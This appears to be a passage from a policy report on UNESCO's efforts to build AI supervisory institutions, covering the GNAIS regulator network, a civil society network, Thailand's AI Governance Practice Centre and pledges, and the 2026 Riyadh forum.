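A readiness assessment can show that a country has no body to oversee AI, but one still has to be set up. UNESCO had been working on setting up such bodies since 2023, and at the Bangkok forum it launched two networks, one for supervisory authorities and one for civil society groups and universities. Thailand also made several pledges.

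### What a supervisor has to be able to do

For example, if a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, a supervisor checking whether the system treats some applicants unfairly needs the legal right to demand records, staff who can test the system, and someone who can judge whether a difference in refusal rates breaks the law. The supervisor also needs the power to require the bank to make changes.

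AI systems are harder to test and judge than older technologies. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute compares AI with aviation and nuclear power in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a collection of expert papers. Engineers can specify an aircraft or a reactor in detail and trace a fault to its cause, so regulators can certify it against fixed standards. An AI system's behaviour, however, emerges from its training and use, often in ways its developers can't explain. Zandermann concludes that supervisors should keep monitoring how systems behave and interpret that behaviour in context.

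He proposes a framework called OBSERVE, in which a specialised unit inside the regulator would monitor systems in real time, keep a library of past failures and corrections, and watch for new risks. The unit would stay in contact with outside experts and affected communities. Its rules would focus on outcomes instead of checklists, and it would build fairness and proportionality into its routines.

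One weakness of this plan is that real-time monitoring requires companies to share live data, which many supervisors have no right to access. Outcome-based rules also leave a company less sure of what it must do and give it more room to argue afterwards. But Zandermann doesn't expect every country to do everything at once. A new supervisor can start by collecting cases and putting someone in charge of oversight. Monitoring units come later, and only advanced authorities would use real-time technology.

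### Who should do the job

A government can create a new agency to supervise AI or give the work to an existing regulator, which can start sooner because it already has lawyers, inspectors and legal powers. Two examples of existing regulators are the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) and Luxembourg's data protection commission (CNPD), which has a department for AI. But regulators tend to look for the problems they know. A data protection office will probably notice a system that misuses personal records sooner than one that gives bad medical advice.

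A dedicated body can cover the whole field of AI. Saudi Arabia has such a body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), but it also promotes AI as a source of growth, which gives it a reason not to find fault with the technology.

Governments also have to choose between one central AI supervisor and many sectoral ones. Sectoral regulators already understand issues such as misdiagnosis in health care and credit in banking, which is a good argument for letting each supervise AI in its own field. However, hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same model, and few countries can hire enough engineers for every regulator. One compromise is to leave decisions with the sectoral regulators and put the technical staff in a central unit they all share.

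This only works if regulators share information. UNESCO devoted a session to the problem at an expert roundtable in Paris on 28 May 2025. According to the agenda, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), speakers were to explore how data protection and market surveillance authorities could exchange information and coordinate enforcement.

### The Dutch and European project

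The roundtable was part of a project that UNESCO, RDI and the European Commission launched in The Hague on 5 October 2023. According to RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), UNESCO would write a report on AI supervision in Europe and beyond, prepare case studies and best practices, run training, and suggest ways for authorities to organise their work. RDI would put UNESCO in touch with its counterparts in other EU countries, and the Commission would fund the project.

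The immediate purpose was to prepare European authorities for the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. UNESCO also wanted to use the lessons in other member states, many of which had no such law to prepare for.

The roundtable's longest session lasted two hours and covered testing methods, including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox lets inspectors examine a system before the public depends on it, but it can also bring a regulator so close to a company that the regulator hesitates to act against it. Three of the papers UNESCO published that November are about sandboxes, including one by Lucas Costa dos Anjos of Brazil's data protection authority.

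### GNAIS

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS) extends this work beyond Europe. It held a closed session in Bangkok on 24 June 2025, two days before its public launch. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the CNPD's AI department, attended. The session covered the network's mission and the benefits of joining, and existing members discussed their priorities, according to CNPD (2025).

By early October, GNAIS had held its first formal meeting at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that participants reviewed the terms of reference, training materials and proposed work plans, and that RDI suggested a structure for subgroups. Saudi Arabia joined the network through SDAIA. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* presented membership mainly as a way to learn from foreign specialists and build partnerships.

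The CNPD, Luxembourg's regulator, and SDAIA now chair the GNAIS network together. The CNPD's *Announcement* of its election stressed fundamental rights and ethics. The pairing may help GNAIS attract countries that would distrust a purely European group. It could also make members less likely to agree on anything that embarrasses a government, such as guidance on police use of AI.

UNESCO has had to look for members in Africa. On 31 March 2026, it presented GNAIS to ministries, regulators, researchers and civil society groups in Libreville, the capital of Gabon. A UNESCO official there said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), an article in a Chinese university's newsletter. This means French-speaking Africa still had no members nine months after the launch. There is no sign that Gabon has joined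 since.

Gabon began using the RAM in 2024, and the recommendations helped it set up a national technical committee on AI and start drafting a strategy.

GNAIS is open to bodies that work on AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or innovation oversight. This lets countries without an AI regulator take part, but some members may have little power over AI systems.

Okaz, CNPD and SUFE all describe the network without saying how many members it has. They mention training, specialised resources and a collection of case studies, mostly for members. Keeping some cases private may be justified, since companies will tell a regulator more if their competitors can't read it, but outsiders then have little to judge the network by. The most substantial public document on the subject, UNESCO's collection of expert papers, came from the Dutch project.

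### The civil society and academic network

UNESCO launched the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy on 26 June 2025, the same day as GNAIS. The network is meant to give civil society organisations (CSOs) and academics a larger role in decisions about AI and help them work together.

Globethics, a founding member, was then surveying civil society and university networks about what kept them out of AI governance. Early results pointed to a lack of technical expertise and money, and limited awareness of opportunities to take part. Its director, Fadi Daou, said these barriers mattered more than political resistance. That may be true overall, but groups in countries where criticising the government is dangerous would probably answer differently.

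The network began admitting members within weeks. UNESCO accepted Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, on 16 July. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* lists the twelve members of the coordination group that leads the network. They include Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group in Chile, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change in India, and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society in the United States. Three of the twelve work for French organisations.

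The network's coordinator, Achim Rosemann, works in UNESCO's AI ethics unit. This gives the groups direct contact with the people who run the RAM. It could also make them more cautious about criticising UNESCO or its member governments.

Their work so far has mostly been training and collecting information. In October 2025, UNESCO named Globethics as chair of the first subgroup, on empowering citizens and civil society. Globethics (2025) said it was designing a course to help organisations use AI and take part in debates about it. The course would address the lack of expertise reported in its survey, but not the shortage of money.

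Another subgroup deals with AI, culture and intellectual property. Its eight members include Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group. According to Homo Digitalis' *Open Call on AI, Intellectual Property, and Culture*, the subgroup asked artists and civil society groups to help design a public repository on the subject, with a deadline of 16 March 2026. Homo Digitalis describes the subgroup as part of UNESCO's AI ethics observatory, but two other members, IT for Change and the Egyptian group EiTESAL, also have people in the network's coordination group.

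The two networks could help each other. Civil society groups often hear about a harmful system before a regulator does, and regulators can demand documents that the groups can't get. Zandermann's framework includes this kind of contact, but none of the published accounts of the two networks describes joint work.

### Thailand's new centre

Thailand's most visible pledge was the AI Governance Practice Centre (AIGPC). During the forum, Paetongtarn and Azoulay agreed to make it UNESCO's regional partner for applying the Recommendation. ETDA said the centre would offer training, certification and research for Asia and the Pacific.

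ETDA created the AIGPC by expanding the AI Governance Center it had run since 2022. According to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice*, ETDA was still restructuring the centre's mission and operations in June 2026, a year after the announcement. ETDA also wants the AIGPC to become a UNESCO "category 2" centre, which would put it formally under UNESCO's auspices. That requires feasibility studies and an evaluation by UNESCO, and ETDA expects the process to last until early 2028.

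ETDA has produced a Thai guide to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. ThaiPR.NET's press release *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”* (2026) summarises the steps. Before using an AI system, an organisation defines what the system is for, identifies the people it affects, assesses the risks and chooses safeguards. It also names someone responsible and monitors the results afterwards. The guide is probably the clearest example of Thailand turning part of the Recommendation into something an office can use. The release doesn't cover how many organisations have used the guide or whether any changed or dropped a system because of it.

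The centre held its annual conference on 29 June 2026, the first day of a five-day AI Governance Week in Bangkok. More than 1,000 people came during the week and over 24,000 watched online. Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta each ran a practical workshop. Google had not attended the UNESCO forum a year earlier. The programme also included a "red team" challenge for the banking sector, in which people attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. IRCAI sent a speaker to the conference (IRCAI, 2026).

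The pledge has also remained in place after a change of minister. Prasert Jantararuangtong, the digital minister at the time of the forum, had promised that a cabinet reshuffle would not interrupt the AI plan. His successor, Chaichanok Chidchob, opened the 2026 event and cited the AIGPC at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The tracker, the money and the targets

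There is no sign of the tool that Paetongtarn said Thailand was developing to track how UNESCO's members apply the Recommendation. In June 2026, the Thai government promoted three main instruments for AI governance in another release, ThaiPR.NET's *ดีอี–ETDA เปิดสัปดาห์ AIGW 2026* (2026): the AIGPC, the impact assessment guide with its toolkits, and red teaming. A tracker would be politically awkward for Thailand to run because the country would have to report on its neighbours and itself.

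The largest pledge was more than US$15.4 billion, or about 503 billion baht, for core infrastructure. The Nation also listed over $61 million for an open-source AI platform and a national data centre, and over $150 million for projects in key industries. It didn't say who would pay the $15.4 billion or over how many years. That is roughly 390 times what the government had set aside for AI research from 2023 to June 2024, so it probably includes private investment, such as in data centres. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell how much of the money is new or how much Thailand has spent.

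The government also set targets of 10 million AI users, 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers. It has done most to meet the target for users. In August 2026, it launched TH-AI Passport, which offers access to more than 30 commercial AI models and a learning platform. The scheme is for up to five million people, and more than 1.3 million registered in under two weeks, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026).

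The programme was controversial before anyone had logged in. The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026) put its cost at 1,621 million baht, or about 324 baht a person if all five million places are filled. Its value for money depends on how many people learn to use the tools well rather than register and never return.

Xinhua also reported that 12.4% of working-age Thais were using generative AI in early 2026, up from 9.1%, compared with a global average of 17.8%. If Thailand has about 50 million people of working age, that is about six million users. The target of 10 million users therefore looks achievable, although The Nation didn't say what counts as a user or when Thailand should reach the target. There are no comparable figures for the professionals and developers, whose shortage the readiness assessment had stressed.

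### Guidance, but no AI law

Thailand had no law directly governing AI when it hosted the forum. New rules seemed close in November 2025, and Chaiyaporn (2025), in *Thailand’s New AI Laws*, expected enforcement to begin in 2026.

Thailand does not appear to have passed such a law. At the AI Governance Week, the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, was still saying that a law should protect the public without burdening innovation more than necessary. In July, Chaichanok said Thailand was establishing a national sandbox for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026). ETDA's next step was an AI Governance Guideline, which Chiang Rai Times' *The Next AI Challenge in Thailand Isn't Adoption* (2026) covered in early September.

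Guidance is useful for a country that is still learning because ETDA can revise it faster than parliament can amend a law. But the companies most likely to follow it are those that were already careful. Guidance also gives people no new right to challenge the decision when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan.

### What the Riyadh forum added

The fourth forum ran from 15 to 17 September 2026 in Riyadh, though Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) gave the 14th as the starting date. SDAIA, one of GNAIS's co-chairs, organised and hosted it. Xinhua's Arabic service reported 1,200 participants, fewer than half IRCAI's figure for Bangkok.

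SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said in the opening speech that worries about the rapid development of advanced AI made it necessary to turn UNESCO's principles into workable policies, tools for managing risk, and institutions able to apply them. He listed Saudi Arabia's measures, including a national framework for managing AI risks and a system of AI ethics labels, both launched in 2026. He also said countries should start from common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures, Xinhua reported. Adapting policies this way is reasonable in areas such as language and education, but riskier for surveillance or free expression, where a government could use "cultural context" to excuse what the Recommendation rules out.

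Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, spoke about growing concern over AI safety and the oversight of increasingly capable systems, a subject missing from the published list of sessions in Bangkok. GNAIS exists to build institutions, but neither of Xinhua's reports on the opening mentions the network, its members or its results, though other sessions may have covered them.

### Reach without compulsion

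The United States leaves UNESCO on 31 December 2026. This may change little for GNAIS at first, because there is no sign that an American agency ever belonged to the network, and the US government sent no delegation to Bangkok. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American. Supervisors elsewhere can still act against American companies that sell in their markets, but they may struggle to obtain documents or question engineers in the United States without help from an agency there.

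UNESCO's loss of funding could have an effect sooner. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*, which covers a meeting held near the end of Azoulay's term, attributed UNESCO's financial problems mainly to the withdrawal of some member states and described a dispute over the 2026–2027 budget. UNESCO leads GNAIS and coordinates the civil society network, so cuts to its AI ethics unit would affect both.

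Even with full membership and a secure budget, GNAIS couldn't fine a company, order a test or make a reluctant government create a supervisor, as critics of voluntary networks rightly point out. But its members keep the powers their own laws give them, and shared training can help them use those powers better. Small regulators that have to examine the same model can save a lot of work by sharing their findings, and one that has already investigated a faulty product can tell the others what to look for.

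UNESCO's collection of expert papers similarly argues that a European working group on AI supervision and a Nordic-Baltic network have helped authorities prepare faster, but its introduction gives no figures to support this. Those groups also consist largely of countries that have to enforce the AI Act. Officials from a country without an AI law could learn through GNAIS how to test a hiring system for bias but still have no right to ask the employer for access to it.
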